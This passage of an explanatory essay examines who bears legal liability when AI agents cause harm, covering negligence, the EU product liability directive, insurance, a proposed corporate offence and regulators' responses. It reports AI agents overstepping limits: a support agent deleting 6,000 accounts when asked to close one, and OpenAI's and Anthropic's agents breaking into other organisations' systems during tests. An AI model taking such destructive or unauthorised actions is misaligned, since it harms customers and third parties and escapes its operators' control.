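| Contract | The company broke a promise to them, and this cost them money | Usually no claim, because they have no contract with the developer |
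| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused their loss | The model had a fault that reasonable care would have prevented, and the fault caused their loss |
| EU product liability | The company made the agent, the agent was defective, and it caused damage of a kind the law covers | The same, with the model as the defective component |

A contract claim is often simplest, because the customers may not have to prove carelessness. A customer's warranty is still valid after the record is deleted. It is harder to prove without the record, but a bank statement or an old e-mail may be enough. In Europe, customers could also claim under data protection law, which treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach.

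The company had no approval step and no cap on deletions, and its newest backup was a week old, all of which would count heavily against it in a negligence claim. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. On the figures used earlier for a capped fund, human approval costs $5,000 a year and prevents an average of $8,000 in losses, so the company was careless under this test to leave it out.

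The case against the developer is harder. The customers would have to show that the model matched names too loosely because of inadequate training or testing, and that this, rather than the company's instructions, led to the deletions. They don't have the logs or the weights. American and English courts also restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, which might defeat this claim before anyone examined the model.

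Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks opacity is less of an obstacle than it seems. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes her example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without the car's data. Deleting 6,000 accounts when asked to close one may be as clear a sign that something went wrong. But it doesn't show whether the fault was in the model or the harness, so it is more useful to the customers in a claim against the company, which chose both.

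Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) needs refinement rather than replacement. He compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where courts have found ways to decide cases even though nobody can be sure that the patient would have recovered with better treatment. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law this would help victims, who can win a manufacturing-defect case without proving carelessness but often have to show that a safer design was feasible to win a design-defect case. The malpractice comparison is convincing. The training-data proposal is less so, because a manufacturing defect normally affects only a few units, while every copy of a model has the same training.

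Claimants can rely on several legal theories at once. Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that GPT-4o validated whatever delusions its users had. Its claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person who is likely to cause harm with it.

### The EU rules from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

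The European Union states in the directive's preamble that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, even if customers only use the software through the cloud. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. This rules out much the same excuse that AB 316 does.

A business that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. So if the mail-order company built the support agent itself on a rented model, it could be liable as the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer could be liable if the model was a defective component. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the company's design or instructions caused the defect. If the model was free and released outside any commercial activity, the directive doesn't apply to its developer, and the company that built a product on it may be the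 only one liable.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, a victim in a case about AI doesn't have to explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, or prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. A developer might well use that last defence, because researchers still can't fully explain what models do.

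Even so, the 6,000 customers would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes, even if people also use the data privately. A mail-order company's customer records are clearly in professional use. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as the value of a warranty that a customer can't prove. Only natural persons can claim, so neither the mail-order company nor Hugging Face could use it to recover its own losses. The directive is much better suited to a case where an agent on a home computer deletes the family photographs, though the owner would have no financial loss if a free backup existed.

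### How contracts move the loss

Whoever pays the customers can try to pass the bill on. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid in the past year. Suppose the incident costs the mail-order company $600,000 in lost orders and compensation, and it has paid the developer $60,000 over the year. Even if the model was entirely to blame, the company would recover at most:

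$60,000 ÷ $600,000 = 10%

A large retailer might negotiate a higher limit, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. The firm that supplied the harness may have a similar limit, and may also require the company to cover any third-party claims against it.

A liability limit agreed between the company and the developer doesn't bind the customers, who never signed it. The EU directive also forbids contracts that reduce a victim's rights under it. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide the bill among themselves.

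These contracts tend to leave the loss with the party that knows least about the model. The mail-order company can cap deletions, but it can't retrain the model or see how the developer tested it. When the company bears 90% of the loss, the developer has much less financial reason to fix the fault. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with some liability for hosts and deployers whose choices contribute to the harm.

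### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine when they can predict and control it. He said that makers and operators increasingly cannot do this with machines that learn, so there will be harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He called this the responsibility gap.

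Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the weapon might make unexpected choices, or the commanding officer if the machine really made those choices. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

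Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that there is no such gap, because blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. People can also demand an explanation or a change in behaviour. Another common reply is that deploying an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it may kill prisoners has chosen to risk their lives.

This second reply seems right whenever the danger was known in general terms, even if nobody foresaw the particular act. OpenAI's staff did not foresee that agents would break into Hugging Face, but they had an alert two weeks earlier and were testing the agents' ability to hack. The gap is more plausible when everyone took reasonable care and something new happened. Even then, it is mainly a gap in blame, because the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them, as when a farmer's cattle trample a neighbour's crops.

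A more practical problem arises when many people contribute to the harm. The customer records were lost because the model matched names loosely, its instructions didn't forbid bulk deletions, the harness had no approval step and the backup was old. A different firm might be responsible for each of these, and each firm could truthfully say that the others could have prevented the loss. Suppose the customers lose $60,000 and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the mail-order company, 30% to the developer and 20% to a harness vendor that has gone bankrupt. If each defendant is liable only for its own share, as in some American states, the customers get $48,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, the customers get the full $60,000, and the two solvent firms cover the vendor's share.

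The problem gets worse when agents hire other agents. Weinstock expects thousands of layers of agents, with no way to connect the harm to any person. Splitting the liability doesn't help if nobody can identify who should share it.

### Blame on the nearest employee

When a complex system fails, the blame often goes to whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator, who had little real control, takes the blame and so protects the technological system and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

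An Uber test car shows how this can happen with AI. In March 2018 it was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

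Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and Uber had designed her job to require this.

Human approval of an agent's actions could create many jobs like this. Suppose the mail-order company makes a support worker approve each deletion, and the worker sees 400 requests a day. The worker will soon be clicking "approve" without reading, and the log will record who approved the deletion. This wouldn't help the company much in a civil case, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence. But its managers might be satisfied with dismissing the worker and leaving the system as it was. Limiting daily approvals and using software to highlight unusual requests would do more to prevent the next mistake.

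### How a lawsuit could constrain an agent

Liability affects an agent through human decisions. The company has to expect to pay for harm, find a working safeguard that costs less than the payments it would prevent, and install it. The agent doesn't need to know about the liability, because a limit on how much it can delete works equally well whether the company added it for fear of a lawsuit or for another reason.

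Liability depends on victims noticing the harm and tracing its source, but some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. Many victims also lose too little to justify suing. If 6,000 customers lose a total of $200,000, the average loss is about $33, so few would sue unless a lawyer combined their claims.

These breaks affect which safeguards are worth buying. The $5,000 approval step saves the company only the part of the $8,000 that it would have had to pay:

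$5,000 ÷ $8,000 = 62.5%

If the customers recover less than 62.5% of their losses, the approval step costs the company more than it saves. People at the company may also not think to make this comparison, because the manager who chooses the agent may not be the one whose budget covers legal claims.

Even a company that expects to pay full damages may spend money on the wrong precautions, such as disclaimers or a monitor that accepts whatever the model writes about its own actions. Negligence law can also discourage testing. If a company's own tests reveal a danger and it launches the agent anyway, a claimant can use the results to prove that the company knew, so a company worried about this may prefer not to run the tests.

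### Firms that cannot pay

Liability also loses its effect when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a small firm runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $100 million, and the firm has assets of $5 million:

expected harm = 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

expected cost to the firm = 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000

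Removing the risk would be worth up to $1 million a year, but the firm has a financial reason to spend only $50,000. This is because bankruptcy limits its loss to $5 million, much as the capped fund limited the owner's loss.

There is good evidence that companies respond to liability. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in controlling pollution.

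The largest AI developers could easily pay $100 million, but no company could pay the full damages for a large enough catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution: make a developer pay punitive damages when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. Courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and experts could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred.

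### Strict liability, insurance and a corporate offence

The main proposals for strengthening liability change different links in the chain.

| Rule | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Position of a careful company | Position of a company with too few assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, and harm caused by it | Pays nothing | Pays what it has |
| Strict liability | Harm caused by the AI system | Pays in full | Pays what it has |
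| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Harm caused by the AI system | Pays a premium | Insurer pays up to the policy limit |
| Corporate offence | Serious harm, by a system the company developed and deployed | Acquitted if it proves that it took reasonable precautions | Small fine, but a court can restrict its models |

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to find out what a reasonable AI company does, which is hard while industry standards are still emerging. Companies would also have no reason to avoid tests that might reveal a danger, because they would pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the danger. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same legal class as keeping wild animals, where the owner pays for harm however careful they were. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the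 University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

Calo is probably right about the courts. Judges have usually reserved this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting, but millions of people use AI every day. Legislators could still impose such liability on a narrower class of activity, such as testing agents' hacking skills with the safeguards off.

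Strict liability alone does nothing about firms that can't pay, but compulsory insurance can. Suppose the firm with $5 million in assets could buy a safeguard for $200,000 a year that cuts the chance of the $100 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. This would prevent an average of $800,000 in harm a year. An uninsured firm would save only:

0.008 × $5 million = $40,000

The firm therefore wouldn't buy the safeguard. If the law made it insure itself for the full $100 million, the safeguard would lower a fair premium by $800,000 and leave the firm $600,000 better off.

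Texas offers some evidence that this works. Judson Boomhower found that when the state made all oil and gas producers post a bond or similar security to cover their clean-up costs, about 6% left the market at once. They were mostly small firms and more likely to have poor environmental records. Environmental damage then fell sharply.

The benefit depends on the insurer being able to tell a safe company from a dangerous one. If every firm pays the same premium, an insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because it no longer risks its own $5 million. In a 2004 study of American drivers, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that wider car insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurers of AI agents have hardly any past accidents to base their prices on, while car insurers have millions. By late 2025, several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission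 to exclude AI from some policies. If no insurer sells the cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban the agents it applies to.

A criminal conviction can do things that damages can't. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence modelled on a British law that makes it a crime for large organisations to fail to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

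Existing criminal offences are hard to apply to such cases because courts usually need an employee's guilty mind to attribute to the company, and none of OpenAI's employees meant to break into Hugging Face. Diamantis, who opposed legal personhood for machines, would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own. Slabe objects that this would ignore how good the company's safeguards were, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour that prosecutors might struggle to prove.

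His version has the advantage that the company must produce the evidence about its safeguards, which only it has. A court could also put a convicted company on probation or order it to withdraw a model, and neither sanction depends on how much money the company has. But the outcome would depend on what counts as reasonable, and if every developer monitors its tests poorly, poor monitoring may look reasonable. The offence would also miss a deployer like the mail-order company, which didn't develop the model, unless legislators treated building the harness as development.

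### Legal consequences of the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported a demand for $100 million, but according to Slabe the two companies formed a partnership to repair the damage. He thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately. The dozen lawsuits that Axios counts against OpenAI concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly contributed to, such as deaths and mental distress.

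Public authorities reacted more strongly. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the testing was safe. They warned that a court could penalise it for losing evidence. The letter itself could not force OpenAI to stop the tests.

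On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California followed with a subpoena in early October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and Delaware had served one by the start of November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware may have the most leverage, because its justice department approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, on conditions that included safety oversight.

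Consumer-protection law fits this case poorly because it usually targets companies that mislead their customers, and the victim here was another company whose servers OpenAI's agents had attacked. The states might do better by comparing what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices with what it did. None of these inquiries seems to have led to a penalty by early December.

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office that monitors AI companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

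Authorities can act only on harm they know about, so a company that can keep quiet about what its agents do may never be held liable for it. The Next Web reports that Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new American state laws on AI arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

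### Whether liability has changed what companies do

A few companies have changed their AI products soon after a legal claim or ruling. In the days after the Air Canada ruling, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website. The ruling, which awarded only $650.88, may have been the reason, but the airline didn't confirm this. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week and released them in September.

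After the death in Tempe, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. When it resumed testing that December, it restored the two safeguards it had removed, putting a second person back in each car and leaving the emergency braking on. This is probably the clearest of the three cases, because the changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong. But Uber had also lost its permission to test in Arizona and faced a federal investigation, so the settlement may have had little to do with the changes.

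The evidence from pollution and oil drilling is stronger, since it compares many firms before and after a change in the law. Calo points to computer security as another field where negligence law has pushed companies towards better testing and controls. Nobody seems to have made a before-and-after comparison for AI agents yet, and AB 316 and the EU directive are too new for one.

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of liability. The company blocked new runs of the test on 20 July, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote to it, and announced new monitoring in August, when several states were already asking questions. By then it had other reasons to act. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported on 7 August that reputational damage was costing the company millions, although no court had yet ordered it to pay anything.
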